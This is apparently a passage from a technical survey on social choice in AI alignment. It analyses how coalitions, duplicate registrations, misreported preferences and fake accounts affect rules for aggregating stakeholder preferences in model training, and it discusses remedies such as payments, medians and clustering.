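The economist John Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can get less by bargaining as one party than by bargaining separately. Suppose three people who care only about the money must all agree on how to divide a dollar. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them a third. If two of them bargain as one party, the solution gives each side half. The two partners then get 25 cents each instead of 33, and the outsider gains 17 cents.

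Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in any pure bargaining situation, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. This result doesn't seem to depend on one formula. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) prove that several ways of assigning values to players in coalitions all give the same answer as Chae and Heidhues's solution in bargaining problems, although they differ in more general games.

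The same thing happens to the three groups. With one seat each and fallbacks of zero, every group gets 0.50. If G1 and G3 form an alliance that has one seat and divides its influence equally between them, G2 has half of the bargaining power and gets 0.75, while the allies get 0.375 each. The outcome is the same if G1 and G3 stay apart and G2 registers twice, because G2's share of the seats again rises from a third to a half.

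Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, designs a bargaining procedure that lets members keep those rights. First, a randomly chosen member of each coalition proposes a division, which needs the approval of the coalition's other members. The procedure then picks one coalition's proposal at random and puts it to the outsiders. A coalition's chance of being picked is proportional to its size, rather than equal for all coalitions as in an earlier version, so every individual is equally likely to make the final proposal.

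He tests the change on a three-person economy in which private information limits what the first two people can achieve by themselves. Each of them can expect 1.135 if they bargain separately. If they bargain as a coalition, each can expect 1.125 under the earlier version, a loss known as Harsanyi's paradox, and 1.167 under the new one. In the simpler case of dividing a dollar, his formula gives everyone a third whether or not two of them merge. Merging then neither hurts nor helps them, which is probably what a developer would want.

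Counting a group's members when setting its bargaining power creates a different problem, though. Suppose two people must agree in order to share 1, so each gets 0.50. The second person then forms a coalition with a friend who contributes nothing to any agreement. Vidal-Puga argues that such a member may still add to a coalition's bargaining power. Applying his formula to this case reduces the first person's share to 0.33 and gives the second 0.58 and the friend 0.08. An association would gain in the same way by enrolling members with no interest in the model's answers.

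Merging can also help the parties that merge when the situation isn't pure bargaining. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues give the example of cable companies that negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets. Two companies on the same side can strengthen their bargaining positions by integrating, although neither takes part in the other's negotiation. By analogy, a group of stakeholders might gain from negotiating together if it deals with several AI developers at once. Training a single model is closer to pure bargaining, provided that any party can block an agreement.

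How a group makes its own decisions also matters. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups dividing a fixed surplus and find that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires to ratify a deal, regardless of the group's size. A plausible reason is that an offer to a group that needs 90% approval has to satisfy more people than an offer to one that needs 51%. If this carried over to alignment, a developer who set equal weights could still favour the group with the strictest approval rule.

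### Max–min and the group of one

The max–min rule ignores repeated entries, but it is very sensitive to new ones. Add a single person who values $y_1$ at 1 and the other responses at 0, and register that person as a fourth group. The newcomer gets $p_1$, so the equal-thirds policy would leave them with 0.33 while the others have 0.50. The rule now raises the lowest value until the newcomer, G2 and G3 are level:

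$$p_1 = p_2 + \tfrac12 p_3 = p_3 + \tfrac12 p_1$$

The solution is about $(0.44, 0.33, 0.22)$. G2, G3 and the newcomer each get 0.44, while G1 gets 0.61.

When one person joins as a player, two groups lose a ninth of their value, whether those groups have ten members or ten million. Most of the benefit goes to members of G1, who didn't need it but also like the newcomer's favourite response. In the pooled game with headcount weights, one person in a million would hardly change the policy.

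The newcomer can also come from within an existing group. Any real group contains people whose tastes are more extreme than the group's average, and registering them separately turns a hidden disagreement into a new constraint. G1 could do this with a few members who care only about $y_1$. Dividing a population by age gives one max–min policy, dividing it by age and region may give another, and the finest division treats every individual as a group. Finer divisions are reasonable to consider because an average can hide people who fare very badly. But the max–min rule applies in the same way whether a category exists because its members are vulnerable or because somebody found it useful to separate them.

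The rule's resistance to copies also weakens when the developer has to estimate the values. Suppose the developer measures each of G2's three branches on a separate sample of annotators. The three estimates will differ by chance, and the rule responds to the lowest. With normally distributed errors, the lowest of three estimates is on average about 0.85 standard errors below the true value. G2 would therefore look worse off than it is, and training would shift in its favour. Pooling the samples of branches known to belong together avoids this.

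### Copies of people and copies of responses

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition on how voting rules treat candidates, called independence of clones. Adding a clone, a near-identical candidate whom every voter ranks next to the original, should not change the result, except that the clone may win in the original's place. A maximal lottery meets this condition for exact copies. If $y_2$ appeared twice in the three-group example, the two copies would share its 20%, but the lottery would still change if G2 registered twice.

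Standard reward training fails the condition. In the example it ranks $y_2$ first, with an average win rate of 0.533 against 0.517 for $y_1$, counting a response's comparison with itself as a half. Adding an exact copy of $y_2$ to the data changes the averages to 0.55 for $y_1$, 0.525 for both versions of $y_2$ and 0.40 for $y_3$, so G2's favourite loses first place because it appears twice. The copy raises $y_1$'s average because $y_1$ beats it easily, and lowers $y_2$'s because $y_2$ only ties with it.

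Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the condition to approximate copies, such as an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym. They require that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes any response's reward, and prove that the standard method doesn't meet this requirement. Their alternative method weights each response by how distinctive it is. If all possible responses are points in a space where similar texts lie close together, a response's weight is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data.

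In one illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to one of those weighted 0.375 gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the others at 0.34 and 0.24. In the three-group case, splitting the weight of $y_2$ between its two versions would restore the original averages and put $y_2$ back in first place.

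Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions of art did after near-copies were added. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and was chosen to show the problem. The researchers don't claim to know how often the problem arises in practice.

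Giving less weight to players whose preferences resemble somebody else's would undo G2's extra registrations, but it would also penalise ordinary agreement. Although a near-copy of a response adds little information about what people want, a second person who wants the same thing as the first has their own interest in the outcome. If 99 people prefer one answer and one person prefers another, a rule that ignores copied players must treat the case as one against one.

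A rule that uses only a list of preferences must count three real people who agree the same way as one person who signed up three times, either as three or as one, because the two lists may be identical. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* discusses a similar case in which AI systems are the candidates and test tasks are the voters. Nash averaging lets an adversary choose the tasks, much as the max–min rule lets an adversary choose the groups, and it ignores repeated tasks for the same reason. The paper objects that evaluators then cannot give one task more weight than another, and that the adversary may use only a few of the tasks.

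### Weights by headcount, stake or group

Preferences alone don't determine how much each player should count, so somebody has to assign weights. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) show that a few consistency conditions lead to a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with $c$ members is proportional to $c^\alpha$, for some constant $\alpha \ge 0$. At $\alpha = 0$ every group counts equally, and at $\alpha = 1$ power is proportional to headcount.

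Intermediate values of $\alpha$ give small groups more weight than their share of the population without ignoring size. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and fallbacks of zero, the Nash values of the three groups would be about 0.55, 0.51 and 0.44, compared with 0.60, 0.525 and 0.375 under headcount weights. But a group of 100 would have a power of 10, and if it split into four groups of 25, they would have 5 each, or 20 in total. Groups can gain power by splitting whenever $\alpha$ is below 1 and by merging whenever it is above 1, so only headcount weights ($\alpha = 1$) remove both incentives.

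Even headcount weights work only if each person's preferences enter the calculation separately. Suppose G2 and G3, which together make up 60% of the population, agree to share a single reward model that follows the majority within the alliance. G2 is larger, so the model learns G2's ranking and applies it with the full 60% weight. The pooled equilibrium moves from 50%, 20% and 30% to always giving $y_2$. G2's value rises from 0.35 to 1.00, while G3's falls from 0.55 to zero. The alliance's total weight is correct, but using one reward model for a group hides the disagreement within it. This may happen whenever a developer collects data under broad labels such as "young users".

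People can be weighted unequally without anyone choosing it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a language model before alignment to a lottery that picks one contributor to the training text, with odds proportional to how much each person wrote, and follows that person's first choice. A KL penalty carries part of that weighting into the aligned model, even if the developer gives every annotator one vote.

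Weighting by stake means that people count for more when the answer affects them more. If it matters twice as much to each member of G2 as to anyone else, G2's share of the total weight rises from 35% to about 52%. Under Nash bargaining, the policy becomes 11%, 67% and 22%, and the other two groups keep some influence. In the pooled game, G2 now has a majority, so the model always gives $y_2$. A modest change in the estimated stakes can therefore change the result drastically under majority rule. Splitting a group doesn't change its total weight as long as each branch brings only its own members' stakes. However, stake weights require comparing how much the answer matters to different people, which the bargaining solution was designed to avoid, and they reward anyone who can make their stake look larger.

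Equal weights for groups are easier to defend when the groups have a recognized political status, as states do in a federation or language communities do in a country with several official languages. Equal weights give G3 the same weight as G1, although G3 has fewer members. The first table shows the weakness of this approach, but fixing the list of groups and each group's total weight in advance largely removes it. If G2 then splits into more branches, they still share one vote.

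The developer still has to decide which registrations belong to the same group. Their preferences aren't enough to show this, since unrelated groups may agree and branches of one organisation may differ, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as membership records or proof of identity. In a common-agency game, fixed totals aren't enough even with that evidence, because the branches would still free-ride on one another. They would have to submit one joint bid or share the bill.

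## Can stakeholders gain by misreporting their preferences?

In the examples so far, people may have registered more than once, but they stated their preferences honestly. Once they know how a developer will use their answers, they can choose answers that steer the result. This creates a second game around the first, in which the players are people or groups, their choices are the preferences they report, and their payoffs are how well the resulting model serves their true preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Figures below without a named source are new calculations.

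### A lie that pays

With honest reports, the pooled equilibrium gives G2 a value of 0.35. Suppose all of G2's members claim to rank $y_3$ first, $y_2$ second and $y_1$ last. Together with G3, they make it look as if 60% of people prefer $y_3$ to each alternative, so the model always gives $y_3$. This is G2's true second choice, so G2's value rises to 0.50. G1's value falls from 0.60 to zero.

The training algorithm has found an equilibrium for the stakeholders' reported preferences, which differ from their true ones. No other policy can beat this one in the reported comparisons, but if the stakeholders reported honestly, a policy that always gives $y_2$ would beat it 75% of the time.

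Each group could secure its second choice in this way, but G1 and G3 already get more than 0.50. Once G2 has lied, G1 can't reverse the result, because the other two groups hold a majority. G1 could protect itself only by committing to a ranking before G2 reports. If it committed to ranking $y_2$ first, G2 would have no reason to lie, and G1 would get 0.50. The reporting game also has equilibria that don't depend on the groups' preferences. If all three groups rank the same response first, whichever it is, no group can change the result alone.

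G2's members don't need to coordinate their lie, because each one who switches moves a little probability away from $y_1$, G2's last choice. If members making up 24% of the population switch and the other 11% stay honest, the equilibrium puts about 4% on $y_1$, 38% on $y_2$ and 58% on $y_3$, and G2 gets 0.67. G2 gets less if all its members lie, because $y_3$ takes all the probability once more than 25% of the population has switched. A KL penalty reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. At $\tau = 0.1$ with a uniform reference policy, G2's value falls slightly, from 0.442 to 0.438, if all its members lie, but rises to 0.46 if about a third do.

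Other rules tempt other groups. In this table, everyone in the lying group gives the same false report.

| Rule | False report | Liar's value | Worst-hit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled equilibrium | G2 ranks $y_3$ first | 0.35 to 0.50 | G1, 0.60 to 0 |
| Best average win rate | G3 ranks $y_1$ first | 0 to 0.50 | G2, 1.00 to 0 |
| Max–min rule | G2 claims $y_3$ is worth 0 to it | 0.50 to 0.61 | G1 and G3, 0.50 to 0.44 |

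The second row describes standard reward training, which ranks responses by average win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that this hidden voting rule can give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Under the max–min rule, a group gains by appearing harder to please than it is.

*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) notes that always choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof when every set of reports has one and the number of voters is odd. If reports can form a cycle, a stakeholder may gain by lying to create one. Suppose G3 truly ranked $y_3$ first, $y_2$ second and $y_1$ last, which would make $y_2$ the Condorcet winner. By swapping its last two choices, G3 could restore the original cycle and get its favourite 30% of the time. G3 would gain from this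 if it values $y_2$ at less than 0.375.

### Following one person drawn at random

Choosing one stakeholder at random and following that person's favourite removes the incentive to lie. A person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then their best option is to report their true favourite. If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, G2 gets 0.475, and falsely ranking $y_3$ first would lower this to 0.30.

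This method is called random dictatorship, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorems explain why it keeps reappearing. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every voting system without chance is open to strategic voting unless one voter always decides or only two outcomes are possible. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, allowed lotteries and proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of two kinds of simpler scheme: those that only one person can affect, and those that limit the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. Random dictatorship mixes schemes of the first kind. A majority vote between two responses drawn at random beforehand mixes schemes of the second kind, but it can return a response that everybody likes less than a third one.

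The pooled equilibrium is neither, and *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) confirms that voters can gain by submitting a false ranking under maximal lotteries, even if they care only about which lottery is more likely to give them the better response. G2's lie is a gain in this sense, because always getting $y_3$ is better for G2 than an independent draw from the honest equilibrium 50% of the time and worse 20% of the time.

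But random dictatorship can miss good compromises. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and an eleventh response is worth 0.9 to all of them. Following a random person gives each of them an average value of 0.1 and never selects the eleventh response. Relying less on chance doesn't solve this, because Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a mechanism that limits chance and respects unanimous preferences is either manipulable or dictatorial.

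Ties also cause problems, because the person drawn may find two responses equally good while others care which one appears. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that the method cannot be extended to such cases while remaining both efficient and strategyproof. Language models often produce near-identical answers, so such ties are probably common.

### When both sides exaggerate

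Gibbard's theorems show that someone can gain by lying, but they don't cover what happens when everyone tries. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work this out for a simple case. They start from the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had proposed describing each person's answers with a list of weights on features of the outcome, such as the victims' ages, and averaging the lists.

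In Feffer and colleagues' model, a minority $D$ makes up a share $\alpha < 0.5$ of the population and a majority $A$ makes up the rest. Everyone within a group agrees. Each group reports a preference vector $\theta$ of length 1, and the car follows the direction of

$$\alpha\,\theta_D + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A$$

Only the direction of the combined vector matters, because the car picks the outcome with the higher score. If the angle between the two groups' true vectors is $\phi$, and the angle between the combined vector and the majority's is $\gamma$, the minority wins a share $\gamma/\phi$ of the disputed cases. Even with honest reports, this share is less than $\alpha$ and shrinks as the groups disagree more.

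With strategic reports, the majority can always cancel the minority's influence. It exaggerates in the opposite direction until the average lands exactly on its own true preferences. A pure equilibrium, in which each group settles on one report, exists exactly when

$$\phi < 180^\circ - \arcsin\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

and in every such equilibrium the majority wins all the disputed cases.

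| Minority's share of population | Angle between groups | Disputes the minority wins if all are honest | At the pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90° | 37% | 0% |
| 40% | 150° | 26% | No pure equilibrium |
| 25% | 90° | 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 150° | 9% | 0% |

The second row fails because the groups are close in size and nearly opposed. When the majority shifts its report far enough one way to cancel the minority's pull, the minority does better by pulling the average round the other side. The majority then has to shift its report the other way, and the cycle repeats. Feffer and colleagues don't study equilibria in which groups randomise their reports.

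They argue informally that members needn't coordinate, provided they know the groups' sizes and where the average is heading. Much depends on the assumption that each group is uniform, since a divided majority would find it harder to cancel the minority so exactly. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority would then win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship gives the minority its way in a share $\alpha$ of disputes. Feffer and colleagues note the old objection that it leaves too much to chance, which may matter more for a single grave decision than for a model that answers millions of prompts.

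### Voting on one pair at a time

More rules become strategyproof if people's preferences are less varied than Gibbard allowed. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model faces a series of choices between two responses. They prove that settling each choice by a separate vote is strategyproof as long as extra support for a response never counts against it. Each vote records only which response a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect.

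The restriction to pairs is essential. In the three-group example, voting on each pair reproduces the majority cycle. If the model only had to choose between two responses, the cycle wouldn't matter, and G2 would lose by pretending to prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$. The incentive to lie returns when the model must choose among all three.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that one set of model parameters can reproduce a random dictatorship's average effect on every person's welfare, exactly or as closely as desired. The developer can rely on that model's own randomness instead of training a model for each person and drawing one each time. Ordinary RLHF has the same average effects as asking a randomly drawn labeler, if training and use involve the same mix of choices. If labelers also answer consistently, RLHF is strategyproof. Lies can pay in the table above because it assumes the developer goes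 on to train the model towards the single highest reward, so a small change in reported shares can change the winner.

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all the achievable welfare, because a large majority with a mild preference can outvote a few people with a very strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data would still be worse off than if the model chose at random.

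### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can give stakeholders a reason to report honestly while the system still maximises total welfare. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the company maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for departing from the initial model. Without payments, a group that assigns every response some positive value, and values some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response.

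The remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. If $W_{-i}(\pi)$ is everyone else's total value minus the penalty, group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{\pi} W_{-i}(\pi) \;-\; W_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy the company actually trains. In the three-group example without a penalty, honest reports lead to $y_2$ when each group counts by its population share. G1 could get its favourite by claiming that $y_2$ is worth nothing to it:

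| G1's report | Response chosen | G1's value times its share | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $y_2$ | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Claims $y_2$ is worth 0 | $y_1$ | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

The lie doubles what G1 gets from the model, but the extra charge is larger than the gain.

Sun and colleagues tested this with two simulated groups and versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one game, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. A group could gain by overstating its size or by subtracting the other group's preference from its own in its report, but when payments were added, honest reporting was best in every setting they tried. They chose among a small set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report, so the test covers a narrow range of outcomes.

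Computing the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how well the others would have done without it. Using saved checkpoints or shorter runs takes less compute but weakens the guarantees. The payment formula also doesn't carry over to the Nash product or the max–min rule, because neither objective is a sum of separate values. The formula also relies on money being worth the same to every group. A company can bill its departments, but the operator of a public chatbot would struggle to bill a religious minority for its influence on the model, and a poor group might understate its preferences to avoid the charge.

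### Taking the median instead of the average

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a method that needs no payments. They show that a single strategic labeler can almost arbitrarily damage the policy learned by the average-welfare version of Zhong and colleagues' approach. The labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeler, cares about, and so gains influence over the features that do matter.

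Making honesty the best strategy can also reduce welfare. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ labelers can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. The proof turns each training problem into an election and applies Gibbard's result that the outcome must follow one voter or come from a fixed pair. The example of the ten people with a shared second choice shows how this loss can occur even with a random draw.

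Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is not exactly strategyproof. Like Zhong and colleagues' method, it computes maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) of each labeler's feature weights and judges each policy by the worst case within the confidence sets around those estimates. But it combines the labelers by taking the median of each weight. Suppose five labelers' weights on bluntness are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. If the last labeler reports 30 instead of 3, the average rises from 0.6 to 6, but the median stays at 1.

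With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, a labeler's gain from lying is at most of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when the labeler's comparisons leave out kinds of response that some policy might give. If everyone is honest, the loss in average welfare is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^*\, k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's responses. Because of the factor $k$ in the second term, doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term the same.

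The guarantees assume that policies can set each feature independently of the others. A language model may not be able to do this. For instance, it can't easily be both very brief and very thorough. The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more labelers join, which won't happen if preferences are skewed. If 60% of labelers have a weight of 1 and 40% have a weight of −3, the average is −0.6 but the median is 1, however many labelers there are. A minority with strong preferences then loses, much as in Feffer and colleagues' model.

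These methods all assume that each stakeholder's preferences are known only to that stakeholder. Hao and Duan instead give more weight over time to labelers who prove accurate. This can work when there is a right answer to check against, but not when people want different things.

### False identities

A group can also lie about how many people it has. Suppose the population has 100 people and G2 adds fake accounts that report G2's true ranking.

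| False accounts | G2's value, pooled equilibrium | G2's value, random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Under random dictatorship, each false account gives its owner an extra chance of being picked, so the method is strategyproof only for a fixed list of people. In the pooled game, false accounts have little effect until there are enough of them to make $y_2$ the Condorcet winner. G2 can also gain by combining false accounts with false preferences. Ten accounts that rank $y_3$ first, $y_2$ second and $y_1$ last would raise G2's value to 0.44 instead of 0.36.

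Payments don't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues' proof covers a group that overstates its size, but it assumes that each group takes part only once. Suppose G3 invents two further groups of 20 people each, both of which value only $y_3$. The model now always gives $y_3$, G3's favourite, and would still do so if any one group left. No group changes the outcome by itself, so no group pays anything.

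Identity checks can stop one person from opening many accounts and keep out people who don't belong to the population. Inviting a random sample, instead of letting anyone sign up, also helps because an organised group can't choose to be invited. Neither measure detects dishonest answers from real people. A campaign could tell thousands of genuine members how to answer, or pay strangers to follow its instructions, and still pass every check. Strict checks can also exclude people who lack documents or have reason to fear giving their names, which biases the result in another way.

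### Do people actually do this?

There is little direct evidence that annotators misreport their preferences to steer language models. The experiments by Sun and colleagues show that certain lies would benefit the person telling them, but do not show that annotators actually lie. Many annotators are paid by the task and may never use the resulting model, so they may have little to gain from misreporting.

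The closest evidence comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), which describes a laboratory experiment with a purpose-built music player. Participants who learned that the algorithm mainly relied on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who learned that it mainly relied on listening time. People adapt their feedback when they know how a system uses it and will be affected by the results. But pressing a button more often to get better songs is very different from lying about one's values to change a model that other people use.

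Strategic answers would also be hard to recognise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. People may answer inconsistently because they have no settled opinion or read the question differently, so a developer can't conclude from such a pattern that someone is answering strategically. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would also miss anyone who lies consistently.

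## What if the data do not show who the stakeholders are?

Bargaining, the max–min rule and common-agency games require the developer to know which preferences belong to which group. Most preference datasets list prompts, pairs of responses and choices, but not which group made each choice. The developer then has to infer the groups from the choices, and this inference determines who the players are. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.

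### Two populations with the same comparisons

Consider two populations that rank the same three responses.

| Population | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| A | 40% | $y_3$ | $y_2$ | $y_1$ |
| B | 20% | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| B | 40% | $y_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_3$ |
| B | 40% | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |

In both populations, 60% prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, 60% prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, and 60% prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$. If each person gives only one unlabelled comparison, no number of comparisons can show which population they came from.

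The pooled equilibrium always gives $y_1$ in both cases, because $y_1$ is the Condorcet winner. It is the last choice of 40% of people in population A and of nobody in population B. In the next table, a second choice is worth 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5, to avoid ties, and the fallbacks in the bargain are zero.

| Rule | Response in A | Group values in A | Response in B | Group values in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
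| Pooled equilibrium | $y_1$ | 1.00, 0.00 | $y_1$ | 1.00, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Nash bargaining | $y_2$ | 0.60, 0.60 | $y_1$ | 1.00, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Max–min rule | $y_2$ | 0.60, 0.60 | $y_1$ | 1.00, 0.60, 0.60 |

A developer who bargained on behalf of population B but mistook it for A would choose $y_2$, which 40% of B rank last.

Maximising average reward doesn't require a list of groups, but it runs into the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a developer can't learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose a population splits 50–50 between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, everyone might be indifferent, or 60% might favour the first response by a reward of 1.58 while 40% favour the second by 5. In the second case, the second response is better on average by about 1.05.

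### What extra answers can reveal

Disagreement on a single pair can have several causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish lasting differences between people, inconsistent answers from the same person, and forced choices by people who have no preference. Anonymous comparisons can't separate these causes, but asking some annotators the same question twice helps. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be how often two different people disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Then

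$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If different people disagree 50% of the time and the same person does so 10% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.8. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data. The formula also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their type, so annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will seem to have firmer views than they do.

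Asking each person about two different pairs would separate populations A and B, because 60% of A prefer both $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$, but only 20% of B do. Repeating a single question wouldn't, because the 60–40 split is equally firm in both. A survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the mix of preference types, given some conditions on how preferences are structured.

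A single question can also work if it offers three responses. Nobody in A would pick $y_2$ as their favourite, but 40% of B would. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) examines this difference between offering two responses and offering three when rewards are linear in known features. If half the users have feature weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one half and the reverse for the other. When offered all three, about 12% of people pick the response with reward 0, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent.

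If enough users each choose once among three responses, their choices can identify the whole distribution of weights in the population, though not any individual's weights. This result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires the responses to vary widely in their features and the questions to be unrelated to the type of person answering. To learn one person's weights from pairwise comparisons, a developer needs at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, which could be thousands for a realistic reward model.

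### One cycle of fitting

If the data show which answers came from the same annotator, a developer can look for groups without knowing anything else about the people. The usual tool is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating who belongs to which cluster and refitting a model for each cluster. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used it to learn several reward models and then applied the max–min rule to them. Their version assigns each annotator entirely to one cluster. The version by Chidambaram and colleagues trains a policy for each cluster directly and gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each one:

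$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of cluster $k$'s share of the annotators, and $P_k$ is the probability that the cluster's model assigns to a choice.

Suppose there are two clusters, each with an estimated share of 50%, and an annotator has made three choices. The first cluster's model gave those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second's gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the annotator has about an 85% probability of belonging to the first cluster. After doing this for every annotator, the developer sets each cluster's share to the average probability of belonging to it. The developer then trains each model on all the comparisons, with this annotator's choices weighted at 85%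 for the first model and 15% for the second, and repeats these steps until little changes.

The result of EM can depend on where it starts. If the models began as identical copies with equal shares, EM would divide every annotator equally among them and the clusters would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore take their first assignments from a simpler clustering method, but warn that EM may still converge to a poor solution.

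### The number of clusters becomes the number of players

Someone has to choose the number of clusters before fitting. Chakraborty and colleagues fix it in advance, while Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. Each cluster then becomes a separate entry in the fairness rule.

Suppose everyone in the three-group example answers all three comparisons consistently. If the developer assigns each person to one of two clusters, the best fit keeps G1 separate and merges G2 with G3. The merged cluster's reward model ranks $y_3$ first, $y_2$ second and $y_1$ last, an order that nobody in the cluster holds. The next table applies the max–min rule to each cluster's average values, again counting second choices as 0.5.

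| Number of clusters | Players | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone together | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | G1, and G2 with G3 | 10%, 90%, 0% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | G1, G2 and G3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With two clusters, the max–min rule raises both players' average to 0.55, but G3 gets only 0.05. The rule can't protect a group that the clustering has merged into a larger one. Tuning the number of clusters to fit the data may not prevent this, because separating a small group may improve the overall fit very little.

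Clustering can also produce too many groups. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities in one of their datasets, but their fairness results list four inferred groups. A duplicate cluster has the same effect as registering a group twice.

### How well clustering recovers groups

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 60 annotators from two equal groups with different preferences. After four rounds, their method placed every annotator in the right group. This was a favourable test, because the groups were designed to differ and the developer knew there were two.

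Chidambaram and colleagues used a harder test based on opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They simulated 1,500 training users, each answering 32 questions with probabilities taken from their country's results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the best available model for each country predicted correctly.

| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
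|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Inferred clusters | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| True country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

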